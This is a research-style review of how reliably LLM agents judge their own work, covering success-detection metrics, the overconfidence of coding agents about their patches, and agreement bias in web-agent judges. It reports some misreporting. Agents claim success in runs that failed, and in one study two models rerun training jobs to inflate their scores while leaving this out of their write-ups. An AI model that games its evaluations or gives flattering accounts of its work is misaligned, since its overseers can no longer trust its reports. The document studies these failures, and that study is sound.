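# One model as actor and critic: how reliably LLM agents judge their own work, and what sharing weights between the roles costs

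## Acting, judging, and the ways one model can do both

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model connected to something it can act on, such as a code repository, a web browser or a simulated kitchen. A person gives the agent an instruction. The model picks an action, the environment returns a new observation, and this repeats until the model stops or runs out of steps. The full record of one attempt, including its observations, actions and final state, is called a trajectory. For some tasks, a test suite or a script can check whether the attempt succeeded. When neither exists, developers often ask a language model to judge.

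The actor is the model that chooses the actions. A judge is a model that evaluates an action or a trajectory, regardless of what produced it, and a critic is a judge whose verdicts are used to train or correct the actor. One model often both acts and judges. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that review their own pull requests and assistants with tool access that decide whether the action they have just proposed is safe to run. A self-judgment is a model's verdict on its own trajectory. Self-judgments are convenient because they need no second model or human labels, but their value depends on how often they are right.

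### From instruction to verdict

ALFWorld is a text-only simulation of household chores, with instructions such as "put a heated mug on the side table". At each step the agent reads a description of the room and the objects in view, and answers with a command such as "go to" or "take". *Multi$^2$* (2026) describes the benchmark as counting a success only when the agent completes the whole instruction. A good trajectory for the mug is short: the agent finds it, picks it up, carries it to the microwave, heats it, carries it to the side table, and puts it down.

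Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, tested six models on chores like this one and found that they tend to put an object in its place before making a required change to it. An actor standing at the side table with a cold mug often puts it down unheated, which satisfies half of the instruction in a single action. The researchers collected 116 such situations, in which objects still needed heating, cooling or cleaning. One of the six models, JEV, is a "decision model", which picks from a list of options and attaches a probability to each. JEV put 63.8% of its probability on placing the object and 14.6% on steps toward the required change. When the researchers deleted the placement from the goal, the share on the required change rose to 77.6%, so JEV could identify the right step, but the placement subgoal diverted it.

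The simulator tracks the mug's state, so its rules supply the ground truth, which here is failure. A judge without access to those rules has only the transcript, which ends with a mug on a side table. To reach the correct verdict, it has to detect that the agent never issued a heating command.

The same kind of error is harder to spot on the web. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent told to buy the cheapest product in a category that has a certain attribute. The agent searched for the product and put the first result in the cart without sorting by price or filtering, and it never checked out. A multimodal model, which reads images as well as text, judged the attempt a success. The benchmark scripts that supply the reference answers also make mistakes. They check fixed rules against a few states of the website, and on some simple tasks they pass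 an agent that bought the first search result without comparing prices. Andrade and colleagues had to repair a number of the scripts before using them. "Ground truth" therefore means the best reference available, which is sometimes wrong.

What happens next depends on how the verdict is used. After a "no", the actor can try again, perhaps with a note on what went wrong, so a mistaken "yes" ends the attempts too early. A developer can also run the actor thousands of times and train on only the trajectories that the judge passed, in which case every mistaken "yes" teaches the model to imitate a failed trajectory. In reinforcement learning, the verdict can be the reward, the number that training tries to increase. The verdict may also go to a person. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that automatically accepts a coding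 agent's patches when the estimated chance of success is high and sends the rest to human reviewers. Bad estimates make this dangerous, because the patches that most need a reviewer are accepted without one.

False approval harms all of these uses to varying degrees. False rejection can waste a retry or throw away a good example, but it usually does less harm.

### Where the actor and the critic come from

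Actor-critic methods are older than language models. They are used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from trial and reward, and they train two components, an actor and a critic, side by side. *Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Konda and Tsitsiklis, 1999) presented them as a combination of two older families of methods. Actor-only methods adjust the policy (the rule for choosing actions) directly from simulated runs, but their estimates are noisy and they don't reuse what was learned from earlier runs. Critic-only methods learn a value function, which estimates how good or bad each situation is in the long run, and derive a policy from it, but there is no reliable guarantee that this policy is near the best. In an actor-critic method, the critic learns the value function and the actor uses it to improve the policy.

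The critic learns by correcting itself after each step. Konda and Tsitsiklis work with costs, where less is better, and the size of the correction is

δ = g − λ + Q(next) − Q(now)

Here g is the cost just observed, λ is the running average cost, and Q is the critic's estimate of the excess cost still to come from a given situation and action. If δ is positive, the step turned out worse than the critic had estimated, and the critic raises its estimate. The actor shifts toward actions with lower estimated cost, but it must change more slowly than the critic so that it stays nearly fixed while the critic evaluates it. The paper's main observation is that designers should not choose the two components independently, because the form of the actor determines which features the critic needs. This is not a reason to give both roles the same weights.

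A language-model critic takes its name and the division of labour from actor-critic methods, but differs in most other respects. It outputs a "yes" or "no", or a paragraph of criticism, whereas a value function outputs a number. It usually reviews a finished attempt, whereas a value function looks forward from the present situation. The most important difference is the source of the judgment. A value function learns from rewards or penalties that the environment produces, so its estimates are continually corrected. A prompted language model judges from what it learned in earlier training, and nothing in the loop corrects its verdicts if they are too generous. *SELU* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a critic of this kind, which looks at the last image of an attempt in a simulated home and answers yes or no, without any reward from the environment.

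### How much the two roles can share

A model can judge its own work in several arrangements. The two roles are closest when they share a single conversation. Khullar and colleagues distinguish two versions of this, one in which the model produces an action and rates it within the same response, and another in which a user asks for the rating in the next turn. In both versions, the action appears in the conversation as the model's own work, and the reasoning behind it may appear there too.

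The roles are more separate when the same weights judge in a fresh context. The judge receives the task and the finished work, with no record of having produced it. In Kaddour and colleagues' setup, one instance of a model writes a patch, and another instance with its own prompt inspects the changed code and estimates the chance that the patch is right. The second instance has the same gaps in its knowledge of the code, but its context no longer identifies the patch as its own.

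In the remaining arrangements, the two roles differ in some or all of their weights. They can run on one base model, each with a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that the system swaps in when needed. Developers can also fully train two copies of the base model, one for each role, so the copies share only their starting point. The most separate actor and judge come from different model families, with different developers and training. They no longer share the errors peculiar to one model, but they may still share errors common to language models.

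To tell these two kinds of error apart, an experimenter has to hold something fixed. Khullar and colleagues keep the action the same, word for word, and change only whether it appears as the model's own earlier turn or as material from the user. Any difference between the two ratings must then come from the presentation. Another way is to keep the trajectory fixed and change the judge. A report that a model approved many of its own failures does not alone establish either kind of error, because another model might have approved the same ones.

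Prompting one model twice also differs from training one model for both roles. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so the open questions are how accurate the verdicts are and whether they are biased when the model judges its own work. Training adds two risks, and good results from prompting are little evidence against either. First, each update for one role changes the weights the other role depends on, so learning to act better might make the model a worse judge (interference) or a better one. Second, if the model's own verdicts supply the reward, the model can raise its score by judging more leniently, without acting any better.

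### Fine-tuning, adapters and group-relative rewards

Three training methods recur in the experiments on actors and judges. One is supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on inputs paired with desired outputs and adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. An actor might be trained on the actions in successful trajectories, and a judge on trajectories labeled with the correct verdicts.

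Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so using one large model for many purposes means storing a full copy for each. Low-rank adaptation (*LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weight matrix W and trains only a correction, BA, which is the product of two thin matrices. The layer then computes with W + BA. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the size of one stored adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Switching tasks means subtracting one task's BA from the weights and adding another's.

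Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a form of reinforcement learning that does without a learned value function. The usual method before it, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is an actor-critic algorithm, and its value model is typically about as large as the model in training. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question, scores each one, and measures each score against the group:

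advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model attempts a task eight times, and two attempts earn a reward of 1 while the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group.

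GRPO can train either role. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it to reward a model for solving mathematics problems in one version of their experiment and for correctly judging its own solutions in another. In both versions, the reward comes from a rule-based checker that has the reference answers. Where no such checker exists, a model's verdict has to take its place.

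### Measuring a judge

Deciding yes or no whether a trajectory completed its task is called success detection, and no single number describes how well a judge does it. Suppose that an actor succeeds on 22% of its tasks, and that the judge passes 95% of the successes and 45% of the failures. Over 1,000 tasks:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 209 | 11 | 220 |
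| Real failures | 351 | 429 | 780 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge passes, here 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of real failures that it passes, here 45%. This equals one minus the true-negative rate, the share of failures that the judge catches. Precision is the share of passed trajectories that succeeded: 209 out of 560, or about 37%. A model trained on the trajectories this judge approved would therefore be trained mostly on failures, and someone who used the judge's verdicts to measure the actor's performance would get a success rate of 56%.

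These rates are plausible. In tests by Andrade and colleagues, the computer-use agent UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded on 22% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging trajectories pooled from OSWorld and a web benchmark, passed 94% of the successes but caught only 55% of the failures.

Recall alone would make the judge look excellent, but a judge that approves everything has a recall of 100%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, misleads in another way. It is a weighted average:

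accuracy = success rate × true-positive rate + (1 − success rate) × true-negative rate

In the example, accuracy is about 64%. A judge that rejected every trajectory would be 78% accurate, because 78% of the attempts fail, but it would find no successes. Considering recall and accuracy together does not fully solve this problem. Andrade and colleagues point out that a judge with about 97% recall and 70% accuracy can still pass around half of the failed trajectories.

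Precision is closer to what matters for filtering, but it depends on the actor as well as the judge. With an actor that succeeds 80% of the time, the same judge's precision rises to about 89%. With the weak actor, the judge would have to cut its false-positive rate from 45% to about 3% to reach 90% precision. A precision figure therefore means little without the actor's success rate. The difference between the two, called the verifier gain, is often more useful, and is 15 percentage points for the weak actor.

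Two more measures apply to judges that return a score or a probability instead of a yes or no. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Calibration is how closely the judge's probabilities match actual success rates. If the judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the attempts it gives an 80% chance succeed. A common measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups predictions of similar confidence and averages the gap between the stated confidence and the actual success rate in each group. A simpler one is overconfidence, the mean estimate minus the true success rate. Kaddour and colleagues found that a coding agent that succeeded on 22% of its tasks predicted 77% on average when it reviewed the finished patches,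 an overconfidence of 55 points.

A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If it scores every success at 0.99 and every failure at 0.98, its AUROC is perfect, but its probabilities are far too high for any actor that often fails. If it gives 22% for every attempt by the actor in the example, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5. The first judge is easy to repair, because a few labelled attempts show where to put the threshold. No rescaling can make the second judge separate good attempts from bad ones, because it gives them all the same score.

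### Is checking easier than doing?

Most designs in which a model judges itself assume that checking work is easier than producing it. If so, a model can be a mediocre actor and still a useful critic of its own attempts. Li and colleagues make this assumption explicit, arguing that a multimodal model can readily describe what is in an image but struggles to choose the right action from it. They report that their experiments support this.

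The mug example gives some support to the intuition. The actor has to foresee that putting the mug down now will leave the task incomplete, while a judge with the whole trajectory can see that the mug was still cold at the end. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that judging after the episode reveals consequences the actor had to anticipate.

The shopping task, by contrast, can be hard to check. Confirming that a product is the cheapest requires looking at the other products. If the actor never did so, the trajectory does not contain the answer, and a judge that only reads the trajectory can at best notice that the evidence is missing. Checking is easy when the trajectory contains the evidence of success, but otherwise it may require doing the task again.

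The figures in *SELU* are also weaker support than they seem. Before any training, the open vision-language model LLaVA judged 56% of attempts correctly in one simulated home and completed 50% of the tasks there. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no verdicts right, while random actions complete almost no household tasks. In a second simulator, the untrained model judged 44% of attempts correctly and completed 68% of the tasks.

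Getting better at a task also doesn't seem to make a model better at checking its work. Chen and colleagues trained small models to solve mathematics problems and found no improvement in how well they judged their own solutions to the same problems. The claim that checking is easier than doing is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that may hold for some tasks and kinds of evidence but not others. A fair test has to compare the judge with guessing, and count the failures it catches separately from the successes it recognizes.

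## How well coding agents predict their own success

Software is a good domain for testing whether a model can check its own work, because hidden tests can determine whether a patch works. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes, typically spanning several files, to real software projects. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, attempted the tasks and then estimated the chance that the attempts would succeed.

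The researchers call the estimated quantity P(IS), for "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t, given information I)

The "I" in the name is slightly inaccurate, because a separate instance of the model makes the estimate. Before execution, this instance has only the task description and the repository. During execution, it makes estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and also has the trajectory so far. After execution, it has the finished patch, already applied to the code. Since the model stays the same, any difference between these conditions comes from the information or the prompt. The estimating agents can read files, search the code and look through its version history, but they can't run tests because their access is read-only.

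### Estimates before and after the work

Each cell below gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in parentheses. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing.

| | True success rate | Before the work | Finished patch | Finished patch, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

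Every average is too high. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. In ordinary reviews of finished patches, 72% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, so a developer who automatically accepted every patch with such a rating would have accepted most of the bad ones.

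The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and no model did better in any column of the table. The best score was 0.26, from Claude when told to find bugs, and Gemini's ordinary reviews scored 0.65.

Oddly, all three models ranked the attempts slightly better before any code was written than when reviewing the finished patch, but the sample is too small to establish that the difference is real. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. These intervals overlap heavily, so three differences in the same direction are only suggestive. Both intervals for the finished patches include 0.5, which is chance level, so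 the reviews may have carried no information about which patches worked.

Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer, which then judges how the code looks and pays less attention to how hard the task is. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before any work began, an agent put the chance of success at 45%, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting in Chromium, which qutebrowser is built on, and there was no outside reference to look it up in. After seeing the patch, a reviewer put the chance at 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

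These results count against the assumption that checking work is easier than doing it, but the reviewers couldn't run the patches, as a human reviewer with doubts normally would.

### Confidence during a run

Estimates made partway through a run could save money if they fell when an attempt was going wrong. Between the 25% and 75% marks of a run, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 17% for Claude. The estimate fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's.

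Confidence dropped in both successful and failed runs. For GPT, the size of the drop had almost no correlation with the outcome (r = −0.03). Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Stopping the runs with the largest drops would therefore have discarded successful work. Gemini is a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the later two.

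Claude's figures also suggest that overconfidence is not a fixed trait of a model. Three quarters of the way through, its average estimate was 10 points below its true success rate, but when it reviewed the finished patches, its average was 34 points above. The same weights produced both estimates, so the stage and form of the evidence matter a great deal.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) later found the opposite error, overconfidence, halfway through long tasks. Agents' confidence averaged 77% at that point, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. In both studies, confidence early in a run was a weak predictor of failure.

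### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Besides an ordinary review prompt about whether the patch is correct, Kaddour and colleagues tried an "adversarial" prompt with instructions to find problems, such as unhandled edge cases, before estimating the chance of success.

A patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows how this can help. Search results were missing an identifier for Project Runeberg, one of the catalogue's sources of books. The patch added one line so that the program would fetch the identifier from its search index by default. The ordinary reviewer noted that the line matched how the code treats other sources, and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, to a function called get_doc, which builds the user's response from the fetched fields. That function did not include the new identifier, so the program would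 fetch it and then leave it out of the response. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance, and it did fail.

Both reviewers had access to the same code, and the model could evidently find the flaw when prompted to look for bugs. But this prompting doesn't always work. In the paper's opening example, a bug-finding reviewer noted "minor concerns" about a faulty patch and still gave it 85%.

Overall, the bug-finding prompt brought the estimates closer to the true success rates. Expected calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed attempts given an estimated chance of success of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. Each review cost $0.52, up from $0.23.

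But lowering every estimate by the same amount would also have improved calibration here, without helping anyone pick out the bad patches. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured how far the prompt lowered the estimates for failed and successful attempts separately:

| | Drop on failed attempts | Drop on successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 12 points | 11 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 points | 5 points |
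| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 8 points |

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's estimates for successes and failures about equally, so it didn't help distinguish them. Platt scaling, a simple statistical correction that fits a curve from raw scores to actual outcomes, improved GPT's calibration far more, cutting the calibration error of its ordinary reviews to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered estimates more for failures than for successes, as would be expected if the reviewer had found real flaws. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so the evidence that bug-finding prompts add information is encouraging but weak.

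Combining estimates gave mixed results. Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work improved calibration for GPT and Claude, though less than the bug-finding prompt did. Taking the higher one gave GPT its best AUROC (0.68) but its worst calibration. Polling models from different families helped even less, because agreement among them was poor evidence that a prediction was correct. Before the work, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those predictions were right. This suggests that much of the error is common to all three models.

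### Own patches and other models' patches

Models might overrate these patches because they favour their own work. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches on a sample of 25.

| Judge | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT appeared to favor its own patches, rating them 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. Both judges were overconfident about both models' patches, so Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference cannot explain the main result.

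That conclusion seems right, and the table may not show self-preference. Both judges scored GPT's patches higher, but GPT also succeeded more often on the full set of tasks, 35% to 22%, and the scores may partly reflect that difference. The judges were overconfident about every model's patches, which fits better with agreement bias, the tendency of model judges to approve flawed agent work whoever produced it. The comparison does not test self-attribution bias, because the prompts did not present any patch as the reviewer's own earlier work.

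### Faulty tasks and newer models

Flaws in the benchmark may account for part of the gap. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, cite a July 2026 audit in which OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks broken, some because their instructions were incomplete or misleading. On a task with such instructions, a reviewer can correctly judge that a patch follows them and still be marked wrong.

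To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that 30 of the 100 sampled tasks were broken and that every attempt at them failed. On the other 70, GPT, Gemini and Claude would have succeeded 50%, 31% and 39% of the time, still far below their average estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%. In the extreme case where all the patches for the broken tasks were actually good, the success rates across all 100 tasks would rise to 65%, 52% and 57%, which would remove most of the overconfidence for GPT and Claude but not for Gemini. The true rates are probably much closer to the first case, since agents also fail hard tasks for ordinary reasons. Wrong labels also push AUROC toward 0.5, so the reviewers may have been somewhat better at telling good patches from bad than their AUROC scores indicate.

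The age of the models is another reason for caution. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% as expired and another 34% as weakened. Nobody appears to have repeated Kaddour and colleagues' study with models from late 2026.

Cuadron and Gupta came closest to repeating the earlier study, using ten models that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They collected 109 pairs of implementations from each model. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect implementation of the same request. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. Unlike the reviewers in the earlier study, these could write and run their own tests. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

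In the earlier study, a reviewer could get an AUROC above 0.5 just by telling which tasks were difficult. That doesn't help in this test, because the right and wrong versions of the code answer the same request. The low score therefore suggests that the reviewers had trouble judging the code itself, and that letting them run it did not solve the problem.

The newer models erred in different directions. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models were much stricter, but they rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. As with GPT and the bug-finding prompt, being stricter did little to help them tell right from wrong. These yes-or-no verdicts pool reviews of a model's own code with reviews of other models' code, so they can't show whether models have become more or less overconfident about their own patches since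 February. They do show that the newer models, like those in the original study, are poor at telling correct code from incorrect code.

The same agents were considerably better at repairing mistakes than at noticing them. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. Without feedback, the agents repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests by the next request. After a single message that verification had failed, with no details, they repaired 28% to 60%. The agents already had some of the skill needed to fix the code when they declared the work finished.

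In a quick experiment, Variengien (2026, *LLMs don't know who they are*) asked recent models to estimate their own scores on an index of general capability, and they guessed too low. A general overestimate of their own ability therefore doesn't seem to explain why models overrate their own patches.

### Confidence in data-science conclusions

A data analysis rarely comes with hidden tests, but one can repeat it and see whether the answer holds. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets, each paired with a yes-or-no question, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

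The researchers ran each analysis 100 times, with small changes that should not affect a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns or replacing the column names with generic labels. They ran another 100 analyses after shuffling each column of the data independently, which destroys any real relationship between columns. In six of the 11 datasets, a "yes" failed at least one of their checks because the average answer was not reliably above 50 or the answers looked too much like those from shuffled data. Yet a single run could produce a "yes" for any of the 11. In some runs on shuffled data, the agent tried several statistical tests and based its answer on the one with the most favourable result.

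A supervising agent then read the code and conclusion of each analysis and predicted how many of 100 repeat analyses, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. The researchers compared this with the share of the actual runs that did. The Spearman correlation between the two, which would be 1 if they put the analyses in exactly the same order, was 0.34 on the real data. It was weaker, at 0.18, on the shuffled data, where there was nothing to find and a warning would have been most useful.

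The supervisor's answers mostly stayed between 30 and 70 whatever the analysis, so it hedged where the patch reviewers had been overconfident. Agreement between runs also doesn't show that an analysis is correct, since an agent can make the same mistake 100 times. The result is narrower than the one for patches, but it is still a practical problem for anyone who has only one analysis and wants to know whether a second would agree.

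### What agents claim in their reports

Most users never ask an agent for a probability, but they do read its message saying that it has finished, which is also a self-judgment. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps for tasks such as email, payments and shopping. At the end of a run, an agent can record whether it succeeded or failed. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a recorded status. This figure excludes agent designs that always reported success, because their reports carried no information. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o.

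Recent models still claim to have completed tasks when their own records contradict the claim. *AgentSWE* (2026) found this when it tested coding agents on building other agents.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more elaborate test, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new method of training language models. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

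The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When progress stalled, both models reran nearly identical training jobs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the measures, and Sol did not mention them. Both described their methods at length as if they were new and effective.

The patch reviewers, by contrast, seem to have been unable to tell good code from bad. Here, both models recognized in their transcripts that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, and two models on one task are too few to show how common it is. But more accurate self-judgment would not have fixed these write-ups, because both models had already identified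 the problem and left it out.

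## How accurately models judge web, computer and tool-use tasks

To tell how much of the coding agents' overconfidence comes from judging their own work, we need a baseline for how well models judge runs that are mostly not their own. The best evidence comes from web browsing, desktop software and customer service tasks, where researchers have compared thousands of model verdicts with human labels or checking scripts.

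### Expert labels for web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark for judges of web agents. It contains 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, across five sets of tasks that ranged from online shopping to IT administration. Six experts on web agents labelled each trajectory for success, side effects and pointless repetition. A second annotator relabelled a sample and agreed with the original labels for success 89% of the time.

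The researchers then tested 12 model judges. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, with a recall of 83.1%.

The benchmarks' own checking scripts had higher precision, 83.8%, but identified only 55.9% of the successes. In one task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The script accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gave this answer in a full sentence was marked as failing.

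These errors change the success rates that a developer would report. On WebArena, a set of self-hosted copies of common kinds of website, the three methods gave these results:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 50% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33% | 53% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22% | 28% | 18% |

The GPT-4o judge overstated every agent's success rate, and the scripts understated it. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. The judge overstated GPT-4o's success rate by 8 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 19, so it does not appear to be biased towards its own model here.

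The judges in this study could read the agent's reasoning, and some of their mistakes came directly from it. In one run, the user wanted a search filter for a particular ID. The agent failed several times to apply the filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated this claim in its verdict. In another, the agent opened the wrong product and described it as the item in the second row and second column, which the user had asked for. The judge had no screenshot to check this against and passed the run.

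### Strict and lenient judges in late 2026

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had much newer models judge 292 trajectories from the same benchmark, about 32% of which were successful. Each judge received the goal, the agent's steps with its reasoning cut short, and a text version of the final page. It returned a probability of success, and 0.5 or higher counted as a pass. The judges included large language models and Kev-4B, a small decision model of the same kind as JEV.

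The false-positive rates below follow from the other figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 35% | 2% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 77% | 63% | 9% | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81% | 65% | 7% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89% | 54% | 3% | 0.93 |
| Kev-4B | 65% | 88% | 22% | 0.89 |

The large models were strict. They accepted few failed attempts but rejected between 35% and 65% of the successful ones. Kev-4B was lenient. A developer who used these verdicts to measure the agents' success rate would get 12% with Haiku as the judge, 19% with Opus and 42% with Kev-4B.

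Much of the difference comes from how readily each judge passes a run. Lowering the threshold makes a judge pass more successes but also more failures. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and by that measure Haiku and Kev-4B are about equally good at ranking successes above failures. Opus ranks runs best, yet it missed nearly half of the successes at a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would have recovered some of them.

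However, moving the threshold does not make all judges equivalent. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, Kev-4B's recall fell to 29%, compared with 65% for GPT-5.6. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide a weakness at strict ones. A developer filtering training data would want a strict threshold because they can tolerate losing good runs. Someone who wants an accurate success rate needs a more lenient threshold, so that false approvals and false rejections cancel out.

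These precision figures are well above those from 2025, but they come from a different mix of tasks. The judges also saw no screenshots, even for tasks that depend on images, and this missing evidence may explain some of the rejections. The strictness doesn't seem to be a general trait of newer models. Opus accepted only about 3% of the failed web runs, but the Claude models in Cuadron and Gupta's test of code review accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations.

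One likely reason for the contrast is that many of these web failures are easy to spot, so they test a judge less than failures that look like successes would. The agents date from 2025 or earlier, and Andrade and colleagues note that some repeat the same actions endlessly or end on a "page not found" error caused by bugs in the test environment. On the runs from VisualWebArena, one of the benchmark's five task sets, their ordinary Gemini 2.5 judge already had a precision of 73%, and one built on OpenAI's o4 model reached 80%.

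On the benchmark's other two labels, the newer judges were much better at detecting repetition than side effects, such as buying an item that the user did not ask for. All the large models had F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 84% to 90% for repetition but only 27% to 34% for side effects, although the sample contained just 19 such cases.

### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues wanted to collect more convincing failures. They fixed bugs in VisualWebArena, whose shopping, forum and classified-ad tasks often involve images, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to build a stronger agent that succeeded on 47% of the tasks. For OSWorld, they used runs from UI-TARS-1.5, which had a 22% success rate. The two benchmarks together gave them about 1,300 trajectories.

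The judges saw the screenshots and actions but not the agent's reasoning, so a false claim of success in that reasoning could not mislead them. They labelled each run a success, a partial success or a failure, and only a success counted as a pass. The last two columns of this table show the results when the judge first wrote down how people normally do such a task, a remedy explained below.

| Judge | Successes passed | Failures caught | Successes passed, two-step | Failures caught, two-step |
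|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% | 90% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 44% | 89% | 54% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 51% | 89% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

Every judge recognised successes better than failures. Gemini 2.5 Lite passed about two thirds of the failed runs, and even GPT-5 passed 22% of them. Andrade and colleagues named this pattern agreement bias. In one extreme case, the judge approved an agent's answer that nothing in the trajectory supported.

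More capable judges generally caught more failures, and failures by stronger agents were harder to catch. GPT-5 caught 86% of the failures on OSWorld but only 71% on VisualWebArena, where the agent was better. Its precision still works out lower on OSWorld, at about 64% against 72%, because UI-TARS failed much more often there. Verifier gain is a clearer measure of where the judge was useful, at about 42 points on OSWorld and 25 on VisualWebArena.

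Long trajectories were easier to judge than short ones, because an agent that takes many steps has usually strayed from the task, for instance by opening one irrelevant application after another.

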